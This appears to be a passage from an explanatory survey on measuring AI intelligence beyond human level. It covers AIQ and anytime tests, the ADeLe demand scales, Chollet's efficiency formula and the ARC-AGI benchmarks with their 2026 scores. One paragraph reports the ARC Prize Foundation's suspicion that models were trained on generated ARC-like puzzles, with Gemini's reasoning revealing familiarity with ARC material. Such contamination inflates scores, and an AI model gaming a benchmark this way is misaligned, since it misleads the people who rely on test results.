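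Hernández-Orallo and Dowe don't expect such hard limits, because complex environments also contain simple patterns that a capable agent can exploit, but they say this still needs to be confirmed for their measure of complexity. They treat the level reached only as extra information about how the test went.

### People against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, used a simplified version of the test, with a fixed series of tasks instead of adaptive difficulty. They gave it to 20 people from a university department, aged 20 to 50, and to Q-learning, the standard table-based method that AIQ also included.

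Each task took place on a small network of cells. Two objects, called Good and Evil, moved around it by repeating a fixed list of moves and left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The player moved from cell to cell and tried to collect the positive rewards. Players could see the whole network, but nobody told them which object was Good.

Every participant did seven tasks of 3 to 9 cells each. The smallest task lasted 20 moves and the largest 80, and all seven together took 350. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols on a screen, with an upward arrow in a green circle for a positive reward. Q-learning received a description of what was in each cell.

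Q-learning averaged 0.259 and people averaged 0.237, where random play would average zero. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). A sample of only 20 people can't establish that the two were equal, but the reported statistics suggest that the true gap is between 0.09 in Q-learning's favour and 0.05 in people's favour, so a large human advantage on these tasks is unlikely.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the result as evidence that something was wrong with the test, not that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They said they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent at all.

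The tasks may have been too simple. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, and their lists of moves were usually short, so a player could do fairly well with just a table of what had worked before. But harder tasks might not have helped people. Participants already found some of the most complex patterns very difficult, and longer tasks might have helped Q-learning more, since it needs many moves to learn.

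The set-up may have favoured the machine. The researchers deliberately avoided meaningful symbols, such as a skull for Evil, that would have given people a hint, so people couldn't use much of the knowledge they normally bring to a new situation. Q-learning was also tuned beforehand, while people got no comparable preparation. The researchers tried 400 combinations of its two settings, running each for 1,000 sessions on random environments of this kind, and kept a good one.

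Insa-Cabrera and colleagues favoured the explanation that the test draws the wrong sort of environments. Random generation mostly produces simple patterns and leaves little room for rich interaction, even in complex environments. They wanted more tasks that involve building on earlier knowledge, dealing with others and responding to a world that reacts. Legg and Veness gave the related explanation that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. They added that the test differed greatly from universal intelligence because it did not draw its environments from a universal machine.

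This third explanation seems the strongest, though it is a criticism of these particular tasks more than of Legg and Hutter's formula. The researchers knew to distrust the result because they already had an opinion about how people compare with Q-learning. But if a test ranked one superhuman system above another, nobody would have a similar opinion to check it against.

### Attempts with language models

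Nobody appears to have published AIQ or anytime-test results for a language model. Cost may be one reason. Playing 10,000 programs for 100,000 turns each takes a billion moves, which would cost $100,000 even at a hundredth of a cent per move.

The closest recent work revives the C-test, a related test that Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. It consists of computer-generated letter sequences of known complexity. An item of complexity 9 begins a, d, g, j, and the next letter is m. An item of complexity 12 begins a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and the next letter is g, because two simple sequences alternate. People's scores correlated strongly with their results on an ordinary IQ test.

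Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, built a new version for language models that uses a small language model as the reference machine. This gives common human knowledge a short description. For example, a list that starts with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia follows the Mediterranean coast. A few words are enough to describe that rule to a language model, but a minimal computer would need a long program.

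An item's difficulty is the information in the best hint that lets the small model continue the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes to do so. If the hint is 60 bits and the model processes 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 70 bits. The examiner starts from the rule and generates the sequence, so it can set problems that it couldn't solve itself, which is an advantage when testing above human level.

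Twelve models tried 51 items, and success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had an estimated success rate below one third on items of 190 bits or more, and the hardest item was 380 bits. The test can therefore still measure improvement over that model, though it has few items in that range.

The 190-bit figure depends on the reference machine. It rises to 283 bits with a smaller model from the same family, which is beyond that machine's hardest item, and falls to 178 bits with a model from another family. Some of the hardest items might also be unfair rather than difficult. Hernández-Orallo uses a language model to look for rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. If the model misses a rival rule, a system could give a sensible answer and get no credit.

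*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, also bases a test of leading models on algorithmic complexity and describes the test as "human-agnostic". Hernández-Orallo objects that the test uses a fixed set of sequences, mostly of binary digits, and that nothing rules out other ways of continuing them.

Sequence tests never require the test-taker to explore, because nothing it does changes what it sees next. Legg and Veness had pointed out this important limitation in the original C-test. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) restored the interaction by having a language model invent games and write the code for them. Reasoning models won 31–36% of their games against opponents trained by self-play, and other leading models of the time won 7–9%. But the models received the rules in words, and the games are not a sample of all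 short programs, because a language model invented them.

### Measuring above human level with a sample

Sampled tests can show which of two agents learns small, unfamiliar worlds better from scratch, even if both outperform every person. On AIQ, a lead of 10 points means an average of 10 more points of reward per turn, for the reference machine and number of turns used in the test.

Like the full formula, these tests give very little weight to abilities that only matter in rare environments, and sampling adds luck. Suppose two agents do equally well except in one type of environment that makes up 1 in 10,000 draws, where the first earns 100 per turn and the second earns nothing. Their true scores differ by only 0.01. A sample of 10,000 programs has a 37% chance of missing this type, in which case the agents tie. Legg and Veness reduce the role of luck by sampling more heavily where scores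 vary most, which in one test shifted effort toward programs of 20 to 40 symbols. But the extra samples don't give those environments more weight in the final score.

Choosing longer programs on purpose, as the anytime test does, doesn't guarantee harder tasks either. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that is simple unless the agent takes one exact sequence of actions, which leads to a complicated part. If the sequence has 20 actions, with two options for each, an agent acting at random would find the complicated part about once in a million attempts. In the other attempts, the task would be easy despite its high complexity rating.

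Random programs also seldom resemble the problems people would want a superhuman system to solve. When Legg and Veness looked through their environments, many with around 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe did not expect random generation to produce even checkers, and thought the chance of it producing a world with other intelligent beings was almost zero. They suggested deliberately adding other agents to the environments, which would make the test richer but require someone to choose the agents.

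## Ability scales based on how demanding a task is

Tests built from random programs can keep getting harder, but few of their problems resemble work that people want done. Another approach starts with ordinary tasks, such as exam questions, and rates how much of each ability they demand. A system's score for each ability is the level of demand at which it starts to fail. In principle, this requires no human score or comparison with other systems, so it might still work for systems above human level.

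### From tasks to abilities

Hernández-Orallo set out the idea in a 2017 article on AI evaluation. He called the usual approach task-oriented, because researchers choose a set of tasks and report how well the system does on them. In ability-oriented evaluation, they instead infer a property of the system from the difficulty of the tasks it can do.

High jumping is already scored by difficulty. An athlete's result is the highest bar they clear, so adding ten easy bars would not improve it, although it would improve a score based on the share of bars cleared.

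An average score is enough for a system with one job, as long as the test resembles the job. It is much less informative for a general-purpose system, because nobody can test such a system on everything people might use it for. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the language model DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. A user can't tell from that score whether the model will solve a particular problem from the competition, and can infer even less about how it will do on problems from elsewhere.

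Once tasks have difficulty levels, a test can also measure how general a system is. In later work, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separated generality from capability. A perfectly general system solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it, while a specialised one may solve some very hard tasks and fail easy ones. Suppose two systems both have an ability of 4, meaning they solve half the tasks at level 4. On a logistic curve with a slope of 3, the first solves 95% of tasks at level 3 and 5% at level 5. With a slope of 0.5, the second solves 62% at level 3 and 38% at level 5. They are about equally capable, but the first is more general. This definition doesn't need a human baseline, though the result depends on the difficulty measure used.

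### The eighteen scales

Zhou and colleagues, who include Hernández-Orallo, turned ability-oriented evaluation into a method for language models called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It rates every test item on 18 scales:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Elemental abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial reasoning |
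| Knowledge (5) | Natural sciences; social sciences; applied sciences; formal sciences; everyday knowledge |
| Extraneous demands (2) | Atypicality; volume |

The extraneous demands make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unusual the item is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common question. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to complete the item. Ten simple sums marked as a single question leave more room for slips than one sum, but they need no more quantitative reasoning. A separate control variable, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will fail, so a question with four options scores 75%.

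Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand), with a rubric that describes every level and gives three examples of each. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves her marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The full battery has 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, so it needs 289,944 ratings. People took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so they would need roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours to rate the whole battery. Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the items instead.

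### Following one model and one item

One of the 15 models tested was DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. It answered every item in the battery, and two other language models marked the answers. In a manual check of 100 marks across all the models, 98 were correct.

To measure the model's quantitative reasoning ability, the method sets aside items that demand more of another ability. If an item has level 2 for quantitative reasoning and level 5 for medical knowledge, a wrong answer probably says little about the model's arithmetic. For the remaining items, the method calculates the share solved at each level and fits a logistic curve to those shares. This model's curve gives an ability of 4.5, so the model should solve about half the items at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

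Strictly, the ability is the area under the curve, which is never negative and is almost the same as the 50% point when the curve starts near 100%. Repeating this for every scale gives the model's ability profile, which includes scores of 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for learning and abstraction.

An ability measured this way doesn't depend much on how many hard items the test contains. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B solved 62% of the items used for its natural science curve, and its ability was 4.3. If the testers included each level-5 item 500 times, its overall score would fall below 40%. But it would still solve the same share of items at each level, so its ability would still be 4.3.

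Suppose the DeepSeek model is given a new question: "A baker sells 48 rolls in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many does she sell in total?" This resembles the items in GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems that is not part of the battery. A typical GSM8K item has level 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logical reasoning and 0 for learning and abstraction, with low levels on the other scales.

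The simplest way to predict success is to put each gap between ability and demand into a logistic curve with a slope of 1. Gaps of 2.5, 3.3 and 4.2 give probabilities of 0.92, 0.96 and 0.99. Zhou and colleagues combine such probabilities using an average that gives more weight to the lowest ones, since a shortfall in one ability can be enough to cause failure. By this method, the model would very likely solve the baker question, and it did solve 90.5% of GSM8K.

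The same reasoning works less well on OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad-style problems with levels mostly around 4. The model's abilities are all slightly above 4, so the three probabilities are between 0.55 and 0.62, but the model solved only 13.3% of the problems. The profile correctly shows that these problems are much harder than GSM8K, though it greatly overestimates how many the model will solve. One reason may be that the problems also demand a lot of mathematical knowledge and critical thinking. Another is that whole-number levels can't separate the easiest level-4 problems from the hardest.

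### Predicting success on new items

To improve predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model called a random forest for each language model. It learns from that language model's results which combinations of demand levels lead to failure. They tested it on held-out items similar to those in its training data, then on entire tasks and benchmarks missing from that data.

They measured how well it separated successes from failures. If one picks a solved item and a failed item at random, the measure is the chance that the solved one had the higher predicted probability of success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more accurate models counting for more:

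| Information used to predict success | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 demand levels and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful of these | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The main alternative was a version of Llama trained to predict success directly from the text of each question. It tied with the demand levels on familiar tasks, at 0.84, but scored 0.79 on new tasks and trailed by much more on new benchmarks. Training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 4 seconds on a laptop chip for the random forest. A third method, based on the average meaning of the words in a question, scored 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new ones.

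The probabilities based on demand levels were also close to the true success rates. The average gap was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

These results are strong evidence that the ratings reflect real differences in difficulty, but weaker evidence that they measure 18 separate abilities. On new benchmarks, the score barely drops when the random forest uses only six of its inputs. Even a single input, GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, achieves most of the full model's performance.

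Prediction on new benchmarks was also worse for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are the most relevant to measuring past human level. In the first version of their work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that the score fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. They attribute this to a shortage of very hard items. If they are right, harder items should help, but that can't be confirmed until someone adds them.

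### What the ratings show about benchmarks and models

Researchers can also use the ratings to check whether a benchmark measures what its designers say it does. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items' levels on that scale average at least 2 and are spread out, with a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it specific if the average is below 2 on the scale for every ability it isn't supposed to measure.

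None of the 20 benchmarks was both sensitive and specific. A set of civil service exam questions presented as a test of logical reasoning was sensitive to knowledge of applied and social sciences instead. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, was sensitive only to attention and scanning, because the model has to find the relevant facts in a long patient record.

The exact cut-offs are debatable. A benchmark whose items were all at level 4 would fail the sensitivity test because its levels have no spread, yet it could be very good at distinguishing strong models. Both examples above also rest on average levels of only 2.0 or 2.1, so with a slightly higher cut-off neither benchmark would count as sensitive to anything.

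The ratings also help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. Evidence that models can reason often comes from benchmarks such as MATH500, where most items are at level 2 or 3 for reasoning. One study that found they can't used problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which are at levels 4 and 5. A model with a reasoning ability of about 4 would do well on MATH500 and badly on the Olympiad problems, so both results could be correct.

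Knowledge levels depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also on modelling other minds. The last result is less certain because it depends on only about 300 items.

### Do the scales saturate?

Zhou and colleagues say that their scales have no maximum, so they don't saturate. They also note that a model's ability scores don't depend on other models. Under item response theory, a model's score can change whenever new models join the group of test-takers, whereas someone could use ADeLe to test a far stronger model next year without changing the scores of this year's models. This is an advantage because the group changes every few months.

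But a test can run out of hard items even if its scale has no maximum. The battery's top level, 5+, covers everything from 5 upward, and the authors acknowledge that it contains very few good items. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, already solved 84% of the battery, so newer models would have even less room to improve.

Several ability scores are above 5, but they come from extending the curve past the available items. If a model solves 80% of level-5 items, its success rate falls to 50% at level 6.4 if the curve has a slope of 1, but at level 7.8 if the slope is 0.5. The slope estimate has to come from easier items, where a strong model's success rate hardly changes.

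To constrain the estimates, the method assumes that every model's success falls to zero at level 20, and it gives this assumption as much weight as all the actual results combined. If a model solved everything in the battery, any steep curve that dropped between levels 5 and 20 would fit perfectly, so an ability of 6 or 19 would fit the data equally well.

The remedy is to write items at levels 6, 7 and 8. Zhou and colleagues expect the new items to hardly affect the scores of older models, which would fail most of them anyway. That is reasonable for models that already fail most items at level 5. But scores above 5 are guesses about how models would do on these missing items, so those scores would probably change.

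### How people set the levels

Adding a level 7 requires deciding what it means. Zhou and colleagues started with the knowledge scales, where they thought of levels 1 to 5 as roughly elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. They noticed that about one person in 10 could answer a typical level-2 question, one in 100 a level-3 question, and so on. They then applied this pattern to every scale as a rule of thumb, so about one person in 10,000 should be able to do a typical level-5 task.

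They also define an item's level more formally, by how large a random group must be to have a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. The group is 10 people for level 1, 100 for level 2 and 100,000 for level 5. They say to take the highest level that meets this condition, but they must mean the lowest, because a larger group is always more likely to include someone who knows the answer.

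Human ability therefore sets the distance between levels, even though no human score appears in the results, so the scale has its own human ceiling. There are about 8 billion people, so by the rule of thumb, a task that only one living person could do would be at about level 11. Higher levels require imagining a larger human population. The assumed zero at level 20, for example, corresponds to one person in 10 billion billion. For a task that no person could ever do, even an imaginary population wouldn't give a level.

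That still leaves a lot of room between level 5 and level 11. But nobody has measured these proportions on real people for each scale, and Zhou and colleagues leave that calibration to future work. For now, a language model assigns the levels from verbal descriptions, and a step from 3 to 4 in spatial reasoning may not be the same size as one in chemistry.

Zhou and colleagues intend a ratio scale, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. By their rule of thumb, though, one person in 100 can do a level 3 item and one in 100,000 can do a level 6 item. The ratio between the two levels depends on where the scale starts. If the numbering had started one level lower, the same items would be at levels 2 and 5, and the ratio would be 2.5.

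They answer that zero has a real meaning, because an item can make no demand at all on an ability. That is true, but it doesn't show that the step from no demand to level 1 is the same size as the later steps. If calibration confirmed that each later step makes the ability to do a task ten times rarer among people, differences between those levels would be meaningful. Until then, it is safer to treat the scales as ordinal.

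### Who can rate what nobody can do?

Human raters already have trouble near the top of the current scales. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the authors rated a sample of 900 items, with three raters per item. They sometimes disagreed because a question was beyond their expertise.

Answer keys cause a similar problem. GPT-4o flagged some items as probably having a wrong answer key, and a human judge with a background in computer science checked 50 of them. The judge agreed on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was unsure about 62%. Zhou and colleagues removed the flagged items. They also removed about 12% of the remaining items, because two language models disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. Removing these items makes the battery cleaner, but the same policy could remove many of the most useful items from a test of superhuman ability.

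People can sometimes judge how demanding a task is without being able to do it. For example, a puzzle generator can add steps to a chain of reasoning indefinitely, and its designer always knows how many there are. Hernández-Orallo's letter sequences share this advantage. Zhou and colleagues considered generating items this way but decided against it, because ten extra steps of reasoning have no obvious equivalent in, say, knowledge of law. They chose to keep the scales comparable, using the human population as the common reference.

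The alternative is to have stronger language models rate the items. People couldn't check those ratings directly, but they could check whether systems fail more often on items with higher levels. If so, that would show that the order of the levels is useful, though not that the steps between them are equal.

### Can a language model rate the items reliably?

GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of human raters. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on an index where 1 is perfect and above 0.7 usually counts as good. The human raters averaged 0.83 with each other. They then discussed their larger disagreements and settled on a consensus, and GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86. But the raters had helped develop the method, so the result doesn't show how well outsiders would agree.

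Individual ratings can still be far off. One biology question asks what results from fertilisation. The human consensus was level 0 for knowledge of applied sciences, while GPT-4o rated it level 4.

GPT-4o both rated the items and took the test, and its success was the easiest to predict of any model's. This might mean that it rates as hard whatever it finds hard itself. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rate all the items again. GPT-4o was still the easiest to predict, and the average results hardly changed, so self-rating doesn't seem to explain them. A much smaller version of Llama gave somewhat worse ratings and predictions, which supports the researchers' expectation that better models will make better raters.

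Other researchers can reuse the ratings too. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems' propensities, uses demand levels to predict, before a model answers, how likely it is to fail.

### Do the scales describe machines or only people?

The 11 elemental abilities come largely from lists in Hernández-Orallo's book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), which draws on human psychology and research on animals and AI. Most are familiar human concepts, and a machine's strengths and weaknesses may not fall into the same categories.

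Zhou and colleagues reply that they don't assume machine abilities are structured like human ones. They left out human abilities such as working memory and processing speed because these reveal little about AI systems. They also didn't derive their list of abilities from the results of current models, because such results don't last. Two studies published within months of each other used the same statistical method, but the first found three underlying abilities in language models and the second found one. A list that doesn't depend on current models can also include abilities that only become informative later, as reasoning did when reasoning models arrived.

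This is a good argument against letting today's models define the list. But the paper also requires every ability on the list to be understandable to people, including any added later. If a machine succeeded through an ability that people have no concept of, the profile could only record the effects under familiar headings. The machine would appear to be extremely good at, say, logical reasoning. Its score could still be useful for prediction, but it would explain the machine's success poorly.

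### Correlated abilities

The 18 abilities often occur together in the battery, even if they are distinct in principle. Items that demand a lot of learning and abstraction usually also demand a lot of logical reasoning and critical thinking. Zhou and colleagues answer that two abilities are different if one can imagine tasks that need a high level of one but not the other. Only two of the correlations between scales are above 0.8, and even those don't rule out such tasks. The most useful scales for prediction also differ between model families, which is a reason not to cut the list to the six that work best today.

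This is a better defense of the list than of the scores. When the method measures an ability, it excludes items that demand more of something else but keeps items that demand just as much of it. Suppose two models are equally good at quantitative reasoning, but one knows much less chemistry. If many of the level-4 quantitative items also need level-4 chemistry, that model will get a lower score for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in their supplementary material that the results depend on how demands are correlated in the battery. A model's ability score therefore depends partly on the choice of test items, though not on how other models perform.

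Among items where no other demand was higher, models did worse at higher levels of every scale except spatial reasoning, so the battery provides little basis for a spatial ability score. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of suitable items and want future versions to include more "pure" items that demand only a few abilities. Such items may be hard to find at high levels, since a problem that very few people can solve usually requires several abilities at once.

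## Efficiency at learning new skills, and the ARC-AGI tests

An ability profile describes what a system can do now, but not how it learned to do it. Two systems could have the same profile even though one learned from most of the internet and the other from a few hours of practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a measure of intelligence has to account for this difference. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

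### How developers can buy skill

Good chess is evidence of intelligence in a person, because people have to learn the game, using abilities that would also help them learn many other things. The same inference doesn't work for machines, because a programmer can write chess knowledge straight into a program or train the program on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet says that with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, developers can "buy" any level of skill. The skill is then poor evidence of how well the program learns.

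IQ tests have the same weakness when machines take them. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests, but only because its developer had worked out a method for that type of puzzle and written it into the code. Chollet concludes that in such cases the developer is really taking the test. He therefore wants tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. Most machine learning tests don't meet this standard. A program that recognises cats in new photographs was trained on thousands of other cat photographs, and its developers knew it would be tested on cats.

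Whenever a machine masters something, AI's critics say that it wasn't real thinking, and people often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Chollet mostly sides with the critics. He says the intelligence behind a chess program was in the researchers who created it, and the program is only what their intelligence produced.

A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all that people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but agrees that it is one sign of intelligence.

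### The formula

Chollet's formula measures information in bits. For each task, he takes the shortest program that performs the task to a chosen standard. The length of that program is the amount of information a solution needs, and he expresses three other quantities as fractions of it:

- **Priors:** the part of the solution that the system already has before training.
- **Experience:** the relevant new information that the system receives during training. Repeating a lesson it has already absorbed adds nothing.
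- **Generalization difficulty:** the part of the solution that is still missing if one combines the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that does well in training. It is high when the real task differs a lot from the practice.

For one task and one course of training, the system's efficiency is

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over the courses of training that bring the system up to the chosen standard, giving more weight to the likelier ones. He then averages over the set of tasks that someone has chosen for the measure to cover, weighting each task by how much it matters. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) gives a simpler version, which divides the speed of learning by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required.

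Suppose the solution to a task takes 1,000 bits and the generalization difficulty is 0.5. Systems A and B both start with 100 of those bits, so their priors are 0.1. A needs another 400 bits of experience to reach the required skill level, while B needs only 150. A's efficiency is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1, and B's is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.15) = 2. B scores twice as high even though both end up equally skilled. If system C's developers built in the whole solution, C has nothing left to generalize, so its generalization difficulty and score are both 0.

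The formula has no human baseline and no maximum, because the score keeps rising as a system needs less information. But nobody can calculate it, because the lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, which are uncomputable and depend on the reference machine, like the weights in universal intelligence. It is also unclear how to measure how much of a chess solution a language model's parameters already contain.

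If a future model already knew how to do almost everything, its priors would be close to 1 and its generalization difficulty close to 0 on nearly every task, so it would score close to zero unless the scope included something new to it. This follows from separating intelligence from knowledge, but it means a low score wouldn't show that a system is weak.

### Should people be the frame of reference?

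Chollet limits the scope to tasks within human experience. He calls the ability to handle new tasks across that whole range "generality", and admits it is general only in a limited sense. He rejects the wider goal of "universality", which would cover any task a system could practically tackle in our universe.

One of Chollet's reasons is the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result about learning and search. If every possible problem counts equally, no method does better on average than any other, including random guessing. A system can do well only by being suited to some problems more than others, so he thinks it makes no sense to call a system intelligent without specifying a range of problems.

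He also argues that human intelligence is more specialised than it feels. People are very good at finding a short route through a set of dots on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule. People are also the clearest example we have of a system that can handle entirely new kinds of task, which makes them a natural reference point.

Legg and Hutter had already answered the first argument. The theorem assumes that all problems count equally, but universal intelligence gives simpler environments more weight, and with those weights some agents do better than others. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a universal measure, but it does show that the result depends on the weights, just as it depends on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter have to decide which problems matter, as does Chollet, who makes that choice openly.

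The scope doesn't have to be human experience. A machine equally good at finding short routes and long ones would be more general than a person in this respect, but it would get no credit for the long routes if the scope left them out. The efficiency part of Chollet's formula would work with any scope, so someone who accepts his definition of intelligence can still reject his human frame of reference.

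### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

Because nobody can calculate the formula, Chollet created a test meant to hold some of its parts constant. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (2019), now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid turning into another. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as some basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, which people have from very early in life. Each puzzle has its own rule. If people and machines start with the same relevant knowledge and see the same few examples, a difference in their scores should reflect how efficiently they learn.

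The test remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. In 2020, the winner of the first public competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition score reached 53.5%, using models that trained further on each puzzle's examples during the test. OpenAI's reasoning models then scored much higher.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but puzzles that require longer chains of reasoning. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score a year later was 91.25%.

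Both tests are now nearly saturated. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, ten entries dated between June and November 2026 all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

Some of this progress may come from training on more data rather than from learning more efficiently. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop and which now runs the tests, believes something like this happened, intentionally or not.

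Its evidence includes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an ARC puzzle. ARC's files represent colours as numbers, and the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colour code nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, though it doesn't show how much of its score came from that.

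### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of 135 small video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

One of the public games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to find out what the keys do, which shapes are dangerous and what counts as winning. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

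The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also had a program press keys at random for a million steps to make sure that nobody could pass any level after the tutorial by luck.

The test's main measure is action efficiency, which is how few actions a system needs to complete an unfamiliar environment. Each key press or click submitted to the game counts as one action. Reasoning steps, calls to other software and retries inside the system don't count. The total includes the actions it takes to work out the rules as well as those it takes to win.

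For the human baseline, the foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and nobody could play the same game twice. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts.

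The foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which means that at least two people finished each one, not that most people could. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people made 342 attempts at the 25 public games and completed the whole game in 145 (42%). In one game, only 2 of 14 players reached the end, so the slower of those two is the baseline for the last level. A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical first-time player would get.

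### The scoring arithmetic

A level's score is the human baseline divided by the system's number of actions, then squared. With a baseline of 10 actions, the scores are:

| Actions taken | Score without a cap | Score with the current cap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 123% | 115% |
| 5 | 400% | 115% |
| 2 | 2,500% | 115% |

The squaring penalises trial and error. Without it, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks. The first row wouldn't occur in an official test, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so a model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 gets nothing.

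The cap is currently 115% per level, according to ARC Prize's scoring documentation. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115%.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. A game's score can't exceed 100%, and the total is the average over all games, so it can't exceed 100% either. A score above 100% on one level can only make up for a weaker score on another level of the same game.

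The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the rules were stricter at launch, when the baseline was the second-best of ten people and no level could earn more than 100%. The foundation changed both rules in April 2026. It had found that an unlucky early choice in at least one level could put the lowest action counts out of reach, so a baseline set by one excellent run partly measured luck, and that a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%.

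Suppose a system gets the maximum score on the first four levels of a game, then takes 59 actions on the fifth, where the baseline is 50, and so scores 72% on that level. With a cap of 100% per level, its game score would be 91%. With the current cap, extra credit from the first four levels raises it to 100%. An AI can therefore get a perfect total without matching or beating the median person on every level, contrary to what the foundation says.

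The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, so they don't explain much of what happened next.

### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

Every leading model scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both figures, and Faisal gives newer ones:

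| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) announced on July 24 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, a record that lasted less than six weeks. The best entry in the foundation's 2026 competition, where all the winning systems can run offline, scored 72.56%.

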